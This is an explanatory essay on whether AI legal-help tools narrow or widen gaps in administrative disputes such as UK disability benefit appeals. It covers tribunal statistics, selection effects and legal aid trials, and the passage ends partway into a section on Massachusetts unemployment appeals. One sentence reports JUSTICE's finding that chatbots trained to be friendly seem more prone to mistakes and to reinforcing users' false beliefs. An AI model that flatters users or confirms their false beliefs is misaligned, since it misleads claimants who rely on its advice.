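# Whether AI Advocacy Tools Narrow or Widen Gaps in Who Wins Administrative Disputes

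## What an administrative dispute is and how a gap in winning is measured

An administrative dispute is a challenge to a decision about one person or firm, such as a refused disability benefit, a tax assessment, a dismissal or a rejected insurance claim. An agency, tribunal, ombudsman or similar body decides the challenge, and courts get involved only later. Thomas and Tomlinson's *Mapping Current Issues in Administrative Justice* describes how each field in Britain (immigration, social security, tax) has its own system. Complaint procedures, ombudsmen, internal reviews, tribunal appeals and judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, operate across these fields. By their count, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) alone makes around 12 million social security decisions a year. People ask the department to reconsider around 300,000 of them and take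 around 150,000 to a tribunal.

People with help or experience tend to do better in these disputes than people with neither. AI advocacy tools, meaning chatbots and specialised programs that explain rights, draft claims and appeals or answer the other side, now offer some of that help at almost no cost. Whether they narrow or widen the gap in who wins depends partly on which gap one measures and how, so it helps to know where in the process claimants win and lose.

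### One refused claim, from letter to court

Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit towards the extra costs of disability, is a useful example because DWP publishes figures for most stages of a claim. Suppose a woman with severe arthritis applies. After a health assessment, a DWP case manager gives her points for her difficulty with everyday activities such as preparing food, washing and moving around. The points fall into two categories, daily living and mobility. Eight points in either category bring a standard payment, and twelve bring an enhanced one. The two enhanced payments together come to £194.60 a week at the 2026/27 rates listed in DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026). The woman scores six points in total, so she gets nothing.

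DWP sends her a letter with her scores and instructions for disputing them. According to the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), DWP must tell her in the letter that she has to request an internal review before she can appeal, what the time limit is, and that she can ask for written reasons if the letter lacks them. If DWP leaves this out, she can go straight to the tribunal.

Otherwise she has one month to request the review, which DWP calls a mandatory reconsideration, by telephone or by posting a form. A different official then reviews the case. If the official leaves the decision unchanged, she can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of DWP and can include a doctor on its panel. She chooses between an oral hearing and a decision on the papers alone. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, notes that most people in England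 and Wales have no representative at the tribunal. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that the cases the social security tribunal closed between April and June 2026 were on average 37 weeks old.

Appeals from the First-tier Tribunal go to the Upper Tribunal, which mainly decides whether the First-tier Tribunal made an error of law and does not rehear the facts. A further appeal on a point of law can go to the Court of Appeal. Judicial review is a separate, narrow route into court, and a claimant needs the court's permission before the case can go forward. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, counted 3,647 applications across all subjects in 2025.

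### Where people drop out

Between January 2021 and December 2025, DWP made 3.6 million initial PIP decisions after an assessment and awarded the benefit in 54% of them, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). That leaves about 1.7 million refusals. Claimants registered 710,000 requests for reconsideration, some from people who wanted a higher award, so more than half of those refused did not challenge the decision. Of the completed reconsiderations, 16% changed the award and 34% led to an appeal, so about half ended with no change and no appeal. DWP changed the decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing in 19% of appeals, which officials call "lapsed" appeals. Tribunals overturned 65% of the decisions they heard, or 3% of the 3.6 million initial decisions.

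Both percentages are correct, but the 65% alone leaves out nearly everyone who left along the way. Why they left is harder to establish. Using a broader set of PIP decisions, Rizzotti and Tomlinson (2026) estimate in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* that around 30–40% of people who ask for a reconsideration are turned down by DWP and then do not appeal. They add that nobody knows how these people would have fared. Reconsideration may screen out weak cases, but it may also deter people who had a reasonable chance.

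Survey evidence suggests that deterrence is at least part of the explanation. In *Personal Independence Payment Claimant Research*, Barry, Blake and colleagues (2018) asked people why they had stopped after an unsuccessful reconsideration: 37% thought an appeal would be too stressful, 20% were too unwell and 20% did not expect the award to change. Only the last reason has much to do with the strength of the case, and even there people may have guessed wrong. Claimants who appeal must also explain their reasons and supply their evidence a second time, which JUSTICE found confusing and stressful for them.

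Other people miss the deadline. In DWP's 2026 interviews with 37 PIP claimants, some could not recall the letter mentioning a right to challenge, and one described spending an hour and three quarters on hold. DWP can accept a late request up to 12 months after the deadline, and Scope's *Reasons you might disagree with a decision* lists illness, caring for someone who is ill and wrong advice among the acceptable excuses. Disability Rights UK's *Appeals and mandatory reconsiderations* explains that claimants can still appeal against the original decision if DWP rejects their excuse. That protection comes from a test case that CPAG brought, as Garden Court North Chambers' *Late Mandatory Reconsideration Scheme ruled unlawful* (2017) reports. Few people who have just missed a deadline are likely to know this. In immigration appeals, where most appellants pay a fee, the tribunal closed 9% of cases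 in April to June 2026 as invalid or out of time and struck out another 17% for non-payment.

Missing evidence is a less visible problem. Many claimants believe that DWP will write to their doctor, partly because the form asks for the doctor's contact details. In the survey by Barry and colleagues, 31% of claimants had evidence they wanted to send with the claim but did not, because they could not get it in time, faced a charge for it or assumed that DWP would collect it. Among those who appealed, 62% submitted further evidence. Tribunals therefore often see more evidence than the first official did, which partly explains why they overturn so many decisions. Prager objects to this in *Lapse of Judgment?*, a paper for the think tank Policy Exchange, arguing that appeals have become a second assessment when they should test whether the first decision was right on the evidence available at the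 time.

The hearing is the last stage at which claimants can drop out. In Northern Ireland in 2025–26, claimants won 58.2% of the social security appeals that tribunals decided after an oral hearing and 25.2% of those decided on paper, according to Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics*. Claimants don't always choose to be absent. In the Upper Tribunal's *PD v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2026), for example, the judge found that a tribunal had acted unfairly by going ahead without an appellant who had asked to take part.

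A representative can prevent losses at each of these points. The early work is mostly explanation and paperwork. An adviser reads the letter with the claimant, says whether a challenge is worth making, picks out the relevant evidence, and copies and posts it before the deadline. Advisers can get stuck too. CPAG's *Mandatory Reconsideration in 2024* (2024) describes a claimant whose written request DWP never registered, and neither he nor his Age UK adviser knew how to move the case to an appeal.

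Before a hearing, a representative's work is closer to a lawyer's. In one case that Law Centre NI recounts, the representative helped the claimant obtain medical evidence, wrote submissions, and prepared her and her mother to speak. Both had been reluctant to go back after a bad first hearing, and the mother's account of the daily care she gave proved important. In the Upper Tribunal and the courts, a representative has to find an error of law, which is much harder for a layperson to spot than an unfair score. Lawyers also talk people out of hopeless claims, which affects the statistics discussed below.

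### Four gaps that are easy to confuse

A gap between rich and poor claimants can arise because money pays for advice, time off work and medical reports. Tribunals and courts seldom record income, so researchers often use a fee waiver (permission to file without paying because of low income) as a sign of poverty.

The gap between claimants who have a lawyer or other representative and those who represent themselves overlaps with the income gap less than one might expect, because charities and law centres represent many poor people for free. Tribunal judges who advised JUSTICE estimated that about 80% of appellants in Scotland had a representative, compared with about 30% in England. A difference that large between people claiming much the same benefits probably reflects the local supply of free advice more than their savings.

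The gap between AI-assisted and unassisted claimants cuts across both. An unassisted claimant has no representative, adviser, software or AI tool. A self-represented claimant who uses a chatbot therefore counts as assisted, as does the client of a law firm that drafts with AI. There is little evidence on this gap. A 2026 review of AI in the justice system found that institutions measure its effect on efficiency but not whether it helps people deal with their legal problems, as Jones (2026) reported in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*.

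The last gap is between claimants and institutions. An agency, insurer, landlord, lender or large employer that handles many similar cases is a "repeat player", in the legal scholar Marc Galanter's phrase, with experience that a one-time claimant lacks.

The same tool can narrow some of these gaps and widen others. A drafting program used only by well-paid people without lawyers would bring self-represented claimants closer to represented ones but widen the gap between richer and poorer claimants. If the agency also used the program to write its replies, claimants as a whole could win less often against it while the differences among them shrank.

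### Counting wins

For any of these groups, the number of people who end up with a better result is a product of three terms:

wins = people with a good case × dispute rate × success rate

The dispute rate is the share of people with a good case who contest the decision. Among those who contest it, the success rate is the share who get a better result. The invented numbers below show how these rates interact before and after an AI tool becomes available. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people with a good case, and A starts with more help and experience than B.

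| | Dispute rate | Success rate | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A before the tool | 40% | 50% | 200 |
| Group B before the tool | 10% | 30% | 30 |
| Group A with the tool | 50% | 50% | 250 |
| Group B with the tool | 30% | 25% | 75 |

Before the tool, A wins 6.7 times as often as B. With the tool, A wins 3.3 times as often, so the gap has halved as a ratio. But it has widened as a difference in wins, from 170 to 175. The ratio compares the two groups' relative chances, while the difference shows how many more people in A than in B get what they are due. Reporting only one of these measures can make the same tool appear to narrow the gap or to widen it.

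Most of B's improvement comes from the dispute rate, the term that official statistics cover worst. Tribunal figures leave out people who had a good case but never brought it, and nobody else counts them. Rizzotti and Tomlinson found that appeals over support for children with special educational needs rose from 7.7 to 18.1 for every 100 initial requests between 2016–17 and 2025–26. The success rate was 93.9% at the start and 99.2% in 2024–25, on a broad definition that includes partial wins and concessions by the local authority. It should have dropped if the extra appeals had been weak, which suggests that many families with good cases had previously not appealed.

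### Selection

In the example, 100 people in B disputed before the tool and 30 won. With the tool, 300 dispute and 75 win, so B's wins rise by a factor of two and a half while its success rate falls from 30% to 25%. The fall is an effect of selection, a difference in results that comes from comparing different people or cases, whatever help they had. If the original 100 still win 30 times, the 200 newcomers win 45 times, or 22.5%. Their lower rate reduces the average, but no one is worse off for having the tool.

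The success rate could also be 25% if the tool hurt the original 100. They might now win only 20 cases, because the chatbot writes worse appeals than they would have written themselves, while the newcomers win 55, for the same total of 75. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers would have to learn how the original 100 would have done without the tool. The best way to do this is to offer the tool to some people at random and compare everyone in both groups, including those who never file.

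The formula covers only people with a good case, but published success rates also include people without one. If group B made 100 more appeals, all hopeless, its published rate would fall to about 19%, with the same 75 wins. In practice, success rates can also fall when fewer people appeal. Between 2019–20 and 2025–26, the number of PIP appeals dropped by 8%, yet the tribunal success rate fell from 76% to 65%.

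Selection also distorts comparisons between people with and without help. For example, according to a minister's written answer in Hansard (1987), the record of the British Parliament, claimants with a representative at social security appeal hearings in 1986 won 47.8% of the time and those without won 18.9%, a gap of 29 percentage points. But the unrepresented group included 57,017 hearings that neither the claimant nor a representative attended, and the published totals imply a success rate of about 9% for these. Claimants who came without a representative won 32%, so the gap was 16 points among cases where someone attended.

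In the counts that Law Centre NI (2026) obtained for Northern Ireland, claimants won 69% of decided cases with a representative at the hearing and 36% of those with no representative involved. Part of the difference comes from which benefit was in dispute, because PIP appeals succeed more often than most and made up 64% of the represented cases but 42% of the others. Among PIP appeals alone, the rates were 72% and 51%. Even that comparison does not isolate the effect of representation, since advisers may take on stronger cases and organised claimants may be better at finding advisers.

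Counting only wins leaves out the burden of losing. Group B lost 70 disputes before the tool and loses 225 with it, and each person who loses spends time on the case and worries about it. Extra disputes also lengthen the queue for everyone else. The social security tribunal received 55% more appeals in April to June 2026 than a year earlier, whatever the cause, but closed only 9% more, and its open cases rose by 63% to 129,000.

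## Three answers and the reasoning behind each

Lawyers, economists and law reformers disagree about how cheap legal help will affect these gaps. Some expect the largest gains among claimants who had no help before. Others expect people and organisations with money and experience to benefit most. Still others think the answer depends on how agencies and tribunals respond to the extra claims. Several writers hold parts of more than one view. Most have American civil courts in mind, so their arguments need some adjusting to apply to a benefits appeal or an insurance complaint.

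### Cheap help where there was none

The argument that AI tools narrow the gaps starts from the price of a lawyer. In *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI*, Stephanos Bibas (2025) notes that poor and middle-class Americans often cannot pay two hundred dollars an hour to fight an eviction, while lawyers who charge that rate may struggle to cover their rent and staff. He says the system works for disputes worth fifty thousand dollars or more and fails most of the others. In some surveys, nearly 30% of Americans' legal needs go unmet because people put up with the problem. Bibas adds that in most other countries paraprofessionals would help many of these people, but American rules against practising law without a licence forbid it. Hadfield (2010), in *Higher Demand, Lower Supply*, similarly concluded that the United States arguably gives ordinary people's legal needs less support than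 most other countries do.

Bibas, who sits on a US federal appeals court, doubts that free lawyers will ever fill the gap. In *Turner v. Rogers*, all nine Supreme Court justices refused to require one even for a father facing contempt proceedings over unpaid child support. Bibas therefore compares AI with having no help, and thinks it is "probably already better than pro se litigants are". Critics call this second-tier justice. The American Arbitration Association's *How AI Tools Can Close the Justice Gap*, a conversation with Sateesh Nori and Tom Martin, responds that AI shouldn't be compared with a lawyer because most low-income people currently get no help at all.

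Some of Bibas's own evidence weakens the argument when it is applied to tribunals. He writes that lawyers seem to matter in courts with formal, adversarial procedures, but that it is unclear whether they matter much where the procedure is informal and the judge asks the questions, as US Social Security judges do. A tool that stands in for a lawyer would then add less at a benefits hearing than at a federal trial. It could still add a lot earlier, for the many refused PIP claimants who never ask for a reconsideration. They need someone to explain the letter and help them reply before the deadline.

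Hadfield (2023), in *AI's Striding Edge*, wants something similar. She writes that for a decade she held up her phone at law conferences and asked why it had no app that could photograph a legal document, explain it in her own language and suggest what to do next. Corporations have people to do this for them, but workers and consumers mostly do not. She thought GPT-4 could do it if developers trained it on actual cases and statutes and made it check its sources, but the companies then building such tools sold them only to lawyers and corporate clients.

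Three years later, members of the public were using general-purpose chatbots for much the same purpose. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, published in September 2026, draws on a survey of 3,287 people in the UK by researchers at the charity and the Administrative Fairness Lab. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233, or about one in six, had used a chatbot for help with it, and 77 of those shared their conversations. They asked about their rights over tenancy deposits and unfair dismissal, and requested complaint letters, templates and plain-English explanations. Legal aid covers few of the problems they raised. One person pasted in an email from their own lawyer. Another asked for a phone script after a bailiff contacted them about council tax on a home they had left months earlier.

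Although the conversations are good evidence of demand, they are weak evidence of benefit because the researchers have not yet examined how good the answers were or how the disputes ended, and the participants chose which chats to share.

Richard Susskind, who has long written on the future of legal services, expects the biggest gains from tools that do something other than imitate a lawyer. Legal Futures' *Susskind* reports that he hopes for "dispute avoidance rather than dispute resolution". For a PIP claim, such a tool might read the form before the claimant posts it and point out a missing doctor's letter. If the tool worked, some claimants who now leave out evidence would get the right award at once and never appear in the appeal statistics.

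### A model of the decision to file

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, give the argument a precise form. Their model describes a person deciding whether to sue in a US federal court, but it fits someone deciding whether to appeal to a tribunal just as well. She can do nothing, hire a lawyer or go alone. Doing nothing is worth zero. Hiring a lawyer is worth

expected payoff with a lawyer − the lawyer's fee

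Going alone is worth

expected payoff alone − the cost of her own effort

The effort is hers to choose. More work on the case raises her expected payoff, but each extra hour adds less than the one before and costs her more in time and worry, so she stops at the point that leaves her with the most. She files if either option is worth at least zero, and takes the better one. A lawyer is therefore worth hiring if the fee is no higher than

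(payoff with a lawyer − payoff alone) + the cost of her own effort

This sum is what a lawyer is worth to her. AI makes her own work on the case easier and more productive. Going alone becomes more attractive, and the lawyer's value to her falls by an amount Shah and Levy call *a*.

As an invented example, suppose that a representative wins 60% of the time and charges £2,000. A claimant on her own wins 25% of the time and puts in effort equivalent to a £900 expense. With an AI tool, she wins 35% of the time and her effort is equivalent to a £400 expense.

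| Value of the claim | With a representative | Alone, before AI | Alone, with AI | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3,000 | −£200 | −£150 | £650 | Nothing before AI; files alone with it |
| £5,000 | £1,000 | £350 | £1,350 | Hires before AI; files alone with it |
| £10,000 | £4,000 | £1,600 | £3,100 | Hires in both cases |

The person with the £3,000 claim did not file before, so her chance of winning rises from zero to 35%. This is the narrowing that Bibas and Hadfield hope for. The person with the £5,000 claim drops her representative, and her chance of winning falls from 60% to 35%. She is better off by the model's measure because she saves the fee, but the tribunal's statistics would show only her lower chance of winning. Shah and Levy call the first person an entrant and the second a switcher. Their formula for the rise in the self-represented share, *a* multiplied by the density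 of people for whom a lawyer was only just worth the fee, counts the switchers. The condition for filing at all determines who the entrants are.

Lawyers can use the same tools, but Shah and Levy argue that lawyers gain less from them because they already write adequate documents, and extra work on a document brings diminishing returns. They also point out that a chatbot may tell people about claims they did not know they had. That would raise the dispute rate, the measure on which claimants without help start furthest behind.

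Two adjustments help fit the model to administrative disputes. Where a law centre represents people for free, the "fee" is the trouble of finding an adviser with time to take the case. The effect also depends on the type of dispute. Shah and Levy expect it to be strongest where cases are mostly paperwork and many people already manage alone, which describes a first appeal against a benefit decision fairly well. Federal court review of such a decision requires finding a legal error in an existing record, and they class it with the complex cases. Their data agree with the model in that the self-represented share of federal civil cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%, although they do not claim to have shown that AI caused the rise.

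The model assumes that the tool helps everyone by the same amount, that opponents do not use it in response, and that the court treats each claim as it did before. Shah and Levy are aware of these limits, and end by warning of an arms race between litigants and a growing backlog of cases that agencies cannot process. People who expect the gaps to widen start by questioning the first two assumptions.

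### What a cheap draft leaves untouched

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Galanter asked why a formally neutral legal system can add to the advantages of people who are already ahead. He was writing about claims before courts and "court-like agencies", so his argument covers tribunals. He attributed the effect more to experience than to money. A one-shotter uses the legal system once or rarely, with either a great deal at stake or too little to justify the cost. A repeat player has little riding on any single case and can plan for the long run. His examples of one-shotters facing repeat players include a welfare client against an agency and an injury victim against an insurer.

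Galanter counted nine advantages that regular parties have over one-shotters. Several come from practice. A regular party writes the contract or the form and keeps the records, has specialists on hand, and gets to know the officials. Its threats are believable because it has a reputation as a fighter to protect. It can risk a heavy loss in one case for a better total over a thousand, while a one-shotter has to avoid disaster. It can lobby for better rules, and it can pursue them in litigation by settling cases likely to set an unhelpful precedent and fighting the promising ones. It can tell which rule changes will make a practical difference, and can pay to see that officials apply them. In an example Galanter takes from a study of car makers and their dealers, a manufacturer might spend $40,000 on lawyers' time in a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its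 future conduct.

An AI tool gives a claimant some expertise and makes it easier to start a case. It does not let her write the agency's forms, spread her risk over a thousand cases or choose which appeals go to a higher court. Galanter thought that even lawyers could not fully provide these advantages. A lawyer who acts for injured people meets the same insurers repeatedly, but professional ethics forbid her to give up one client's case to gain something for the next, whereas the insurer's lawyer may do this with the insurer's cases. A chatbot that drafts appeals for thousands of strangers is in much the same position as the claimants' lawyer. Not all of this carries over to benefits appeals. For instance, First-tier Tribunal decisions set no binding precedent, so trying to win favourable rules matters only in the few cases that go further.

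Galanter leaves open the possibility that a large number of claims will help claimants. He quotes a lawyer for Mobilization for Youth, an American anti-poverty programme, who said that a welfare department could buy off one claimant and leave the law as it was, but that buying off a thousand would in effect change the law. AI tools might well produce claims on that scale. However, the programme's lawyers coordinated their cases and worked with organised welfare recipients, and people who file separately using chatbots have nobody doing this for them.

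The gaps among claimants could also widen. Simshaw (2022), in *Access to A.I. Justice*, describes three feared outcomes. People with money might keep human lawyers while everyone else makes do with inferior machines. Or the machines might be excellent but so expensive to buy and adapt that only large firms and their clients benefit, and the "technology rich will get richer", in law professor Peter Yu's phrase. Or AI might disappoint and leave things as they are. Simshaw wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and the third outcome now looks less likely, at least on the technical side, since GPT-4 passed a simulated US bar exam in 2023.

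The other two answers could both be true. Slaw's *A Digital Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), a commentary on Canadian law, predicts that better software will give lawyers "an immense leg-up on an already-struggling demographic", meaning people who represent themselves. Law360's *AI Legal Tools Could Be Too Pricey For Those Most In Need* reports that, besides price, a New York State Bar Association task force named the lack of computers and internet access and little practice in using AI as obstacles. The task force's chair, Vivian Wesson, thought the broadband problem should be solved before anyone discussed the cost of the tools.

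A more lasting worry is that the tools favour people who can judge their output. Simshaw points out that consumers without legal or technical knowledge will often fail to notice that a tool has harmed them. For example, two people might ask a chatbot to appeal against a PIP refusal and both get a fluent letter about their diagnoses, even though PIP points depend on what a person can do. The one who had been through an appeal before would notice the problem and ask for a new draft about washing and cooking, while the other would post the letter. JUSTICE adds that training chatbots to be friendly seems to make them more prone to mistakes and to reinforcing false beliefs, and that many of the people in its study wanted reassurance along with advice.

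On the other side, Shah and Levy note that in experiments with AI in writing, customer service and consulting, the gains often went mainly to the weaker workers, although studies of software developers and entrepreneurs were exceptions. The employees in those experiments already understood their work to some degree, which is less true of someone reading a refusal letter for the first time.

The JUSTICE survey supports the pessimists on who uses chatbots. Among people with a recent legal problem, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used one, against 10% of those aged 55 to 64, and users were also more likely to be male and to have a job. Users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, including friends and search engines, while everyone else drew on 1.9. Only 6% of users relied on the chatbot alone. JUSTICE suggests that the gap may be widening for women, older people and the unemployed, but it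 infers this from usage, since the survey did not record who won. The survey also recruited through Prolific, an online panel, so it excludes people who are offline, who are probably the worst placed.

Users were less likely than others to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) and somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a helpline. The switching that Shah and Levy describe could explain the lower figure for solicitors, but so could users having had less money to begin with.

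### What the institution does next

The first two arguments more or less assume that an agency or tribunal decides each claim on its merits, at the same speed, however many arrive. The third view drops this assumption. Shah and Levy observe that only Congress can add federal judges and that official guidance bars existing judges from drafting opinions with AI, so the number of decisions judges can issue can hardly grow.

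A small excess of new cases does lasting damage under those conditions. Suppose a tribunal receives and closes 1,000 cases a month. If AI brings in 10% more, the queue grows by 100 cases a month. After a year it is 1,200 cases longer, which adds more than a month to everyone's wait, and it keeps growing until the tribunal gets more staff, works faster or discourages people from filing. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) says there is a strong case for AI in the parts of the justice system under most pressure, where backlogs are long and many people go without advice. Extra claims would also do the most harm there.

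A longer wait is harder on claimants without savings, who may not manage without the benefit in the meantime. Galanter argued that overload protects whoever already holds the money, which in a benefit refusal is the agency. He also expected overloaded institutions to adopt restrictive rules to discourage claims. On the other hand, people who would not otherwise have filed at least have a place in the queue.

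Restrictive rules have a respectable defence. The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that making people spend time and effort applying for public benefits can improve targeting, because those with little to gain will stay away. The same logic applies to disputes. A person files if her chance of winning multiplied by the value of the award is greater than the value of the time and effort that filing takes. For an award of £1,000, someone with a 60% chance expects £600 and someone with a 10% chance expects £100, so a form that takes £200 worth of each person's time and effort deters only the second person.

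This works only if the form is about equally burdensome for both people. If the person with the strong claim is ill and finds the form as burdensome as losing £700, she gives up. If a chatbot reduces that burden to the equivalent of £20 for the person with the weak claim, he files, and the form has excluded the wrong person. The agency might respond by raising the bar, meaning any change that makes a claim more expensive or harder to bring or to win. A longer form would hardly affect the chatbot user, while the person without one would bear the full extra burden. Requiring a doctor's letter or an interview would make the burden more equal, but it would shut out people who cannot get an appointment.

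Good drafting also used to help officials sort claims. A clear, well-organised letter took time and some understanding of the rules, and people with a strong case had more reason to make the effort. Jessica Etherington, a lawyer who advises regulators, writes in *The "Inequality of Arms" Problem* (2026) that decision-makers often treated clarity, structure and legal coherence as signs of careful thought, and that AI has made those signs less reliable. An invented example with 100 strong and 100 weak claims shows who loses as a result.

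| | Strong claims | Weak claims | Chance that the claim is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well drafted, before AI | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Plainly written, before AI | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| Well drafted, with AI | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| Plainly written, with AI | 5 | 10 | 33% |

An official now has much less reason to expect a strong case from a well-drafted letter, but her expectations of a plainly written one need not change. The difference between the two kinds of letter has shrunk from 42 percentage points to 18, so the author of a plain letter is at less of a disadvantage than before.

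People who already wrote good letters for strong claims lose out. Suppose that the official has time to examine 80 letters closely and always starts with the well-drafted ones. Before AI there were 80 of these, so she examined them all and found 60 strong claims. With AI there are 185, and if she picks 80 at random, she will find about 41 strong claims, about 26 from people who already wrote well and 15 from people the tool helped. The gap between these two groups has narrowed, but she finds about a third fewer strong claims. Strong claims in plainly written letters get no close look with or without AI.

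The weaker signal hurts the 15 people who still write plainly only if the official or the agency reacts to it. The official might start to examine every letter closely, which would give the 15 a fair hearing but also a longer wait, or the agency might add a requirement that tool users can meet more easily.

That conclusion depends on the numbers assumed here, in which the tool turns seven in eight plain letters into well-drafted ones, whether the claim is strong or weak. If people with strong claims were more likely to use the tool, so that only 70 of the weak claims were well drafted, 5 strong and 30 weak claims would still be in plain letters. The chance that a plainly written claim is strong would then drop to 14%. An official who noticed this would have reason to treat a plain letter as a sign of a weak claim, which would hurt the five people who sent plain letters with strong claims,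 even though no rule had changed.

Institutions have some choice about the further step. Etherington suggests templates, page limits, less attention to style, and more weight on documents and conversations with the parties. A template with the relevant questions could help an unassisted claimant who had no idea what to write, and a page limit wouldn't affect one who writes a single page. But relying more on documents from the time of the events would be harder on claimants who kept none.

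A more ambitious response is to make the process easier. In *Rebooting Justice* (2017), Bibas and Barton propose that the courts ordinary Americans use most should assume nobody has a lawyer and simplify their procedures accordingly. In The Regulatory Review's *Simpler Justice* (2018), they propose that online systems settle the easiest disputes and leave the complicated ones to people. According to Galanter, California's Industrial Accident Commission went further in its early days. It told injured workers about their rights, filed their applications and checked their medical records, so that they needed little money or skill to obtain their benefits. Galanter expected such help to reduce the experienced side's advantages, but he noticed that agencies like this tend to drift back towards waiting for the parties to do the work.

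### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts, including whether help with a case changes the result at all. If claimants with a representative win more often mainly because advisers pick stronger cases, a cheap substitute for the adviser will change little, whoever has it. Bibas's doubts about the value of lawyers in informal hearings make this a serious possibility for tribunals.

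The hope that gaps will narrow depends on the tools reaching Shah and Levy's entrants, people who would otherwise have done nothing. The evidence so far suggests that users tend to be younger, employed people with several other sources of help. But adoption is still at an early stage, and one in six people with a legal problem has tried the tools.

A chatbot could lead many more people to dispute a decision without helping them win, if it drafts the wrong arguments. Success rates alone can't show whether it helps, because the people who use it may have stronger or weaker cases than those who don't.

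The views also differ on whether the other side gains as much. Shah and Levy think professionals have less to gain from each document, while Galanter's argument suggests that an insurer with thousands of similar cases can gain far more from a single investment in software. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology adds that, in an adversarial system, even wide and effective use of AI may not help people reach their legal goals. This problem matters less in a benefits appeal, where DWP mainly defends a decision it has already written down, than in an employment claim against a company with lawyers.

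Finally, the effect of higher requirements depends on whom they exclude. Nichols and Zeckhauser's reasoning favours a hurdle that mostly stops hopeless claims, but in theory a hurdle could just as easily stop mostly people who are ill, poor or without a chatbot.

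## Whether help with a case changes who wins: evidence from legal aid

Legal aid offices, law students and volunteers were helping people with disputes long before chatbots existed, and researchers have tried to measure how much that help changed the results. A representative writes the appeal, collects evidence, keeps the case on track and speaks at the hearing. A tool that drafts well at almost no cost should raise people's success rate if they lose because they write poor appeals, but it should help less if they lose because a doctor's letter is missing, they missed a deadline or they could not answer the questions at the hearing.

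The best evidence comes from four American experiments. One was about unemployment benefits, an ordinary administrative dispute. The other three were about evictions, which go straight to court, where the landlord usually has a lawyer. The eviction results apply better to disputes with an active opponent, such as employment claims, than to benefits appeals.

### Why comparing people with and without lawyers misleads

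A 2006 study of unemployment appeals in the Boston area compared claimants with and without a representative at the hearing and estimated that representation raised the chance of winning by 19 to 24 percentage points. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) reported on a randomised trial conducted in the same system a few years later and found no evidence of a large effect. The paper also reviewed dozens of earlier studies of what lawyers achieve in civil disputes and concluded that almost none were credible, with the main exceptions being two that had also used random assignment.

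One problem is selection. Greiner and Pattanayak guess that the energy, persistence and articulateness it takes to find a free lawyer also help at a hearing, and they call claimants with these qualities "Go-Getters". Suppose, as an invented example, that representatives make no difference, and that persistent claimants win 80% of the time and others 40%. If 40 of 50 claimants with a representative are persistent, and 10 of 50 without one are, the first group wins 36 cases (72%) and the second wins 24 (48%). The 24-point gap comes entirely from the difference in persistence.

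Lawyers also choose their clients. The US Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews deportation cases, once credited its free representation programme with better results, although according to its own report the programme picked the strongest cases.

Many of the older studies also counted only cases that reached a hearing. An adviser who talks clients out of weak appeals raises the success rate of the remaining clients without winning them anything extra, while an adviser who persuades a nervous client with a doubtful case to attend lowers it.

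Selection can even make lawyers look harmful. In seven of more than a dozen studies of American juvenile courts, young people with a lawyer were more likely to end up in custody or away from home. A likely reason is that, since a Supreme Court ruling in 1967, a court cannot lock up a juvenile for long unless they have had a lawyer or waived the right to one. Judges who expected to order custody therefore had good reason to make sure a lawyer was there.

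Researchers often try to correct for these differences using case files, but the files do not record persistence. In the Boston trial, claimants' education did little to predict how well they would manage alone. The student advocates also rated the strength of each case after the first interview, but adding their ratings to the analysis did not make the estimates more precise. The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur instead combined a selection of the older studies to calculate the smallest and largest effects consistent with them. Greiner and Pattanayak admire the attempt but point out that the range is wide and the true effect could lie anywhere within it.

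Comparisons of chatbot users with other claimants have the same weakness, because the users in the JUSTICE survey had several other sources of help and so seem a lot like Go-Getters.

### Being offered help and using it

Legal aid offices turn many people away, so they can choose by lottery whom to help. Apart from chance differences, the people offered help are then like those turned away in persistence, strength of case and everything else that nobody can measure. But researchers can randomize only the offer of help. They cannot force a claimant to accept a lawyer or stop someone who loses the draw from finding one elsewhere.

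A trial can therefore measure two effects. The effect of the offer is the difference in results between everyone who received an offer and everyone who did not, whether or not they went on to use a lawyer. Greiner and Pattanayak defended counting people who never used the lawyer, which many readers of their drafts thought silly, with an analogy from American football. A coach who is deciding whether to call more passing plays should count the incomplete passes. The offer is also the only part of the process that a charity or government controls.

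The effect of using help requires a further step. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of use = difference in results between the two groups ÷ difference in the share who had help

If an offer of representation raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, and 90% of people with an offer have a representative compared with 40% of those without one, the estimated effect of having a representative is 5 ÷ 0.5, or 10 points. This assumes that the offer affects success only by leading to representation. The estimate applies only to people who would have a representative only if offered one, not to those who would have found one anyway or would never have used one.

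The difference between being offered help and using it also matters in trials of AI tools. If a charity offers a chatbot to half of its callers, and many of the others already use a free one, the effect of the offer will be small even if chatbots help a great deal.

### Unemployment appeals in Massachusetts

A worker in Massachusetts who loses a job can claim unemployment benefits, and the former employer can object. Employers have a reason to object because their taxes rise when former staff claim successfully. A claims adjuster collects documents and accounts from both sides and makes a decision. The loser can appeal by mailing back a form that comes with the decision. An examiner then hears the whole case again, usually in about an hour. A worker who resigned has to show good cause for leaving, while an employer that dismissed a worker has to show good cause for the dismissal.

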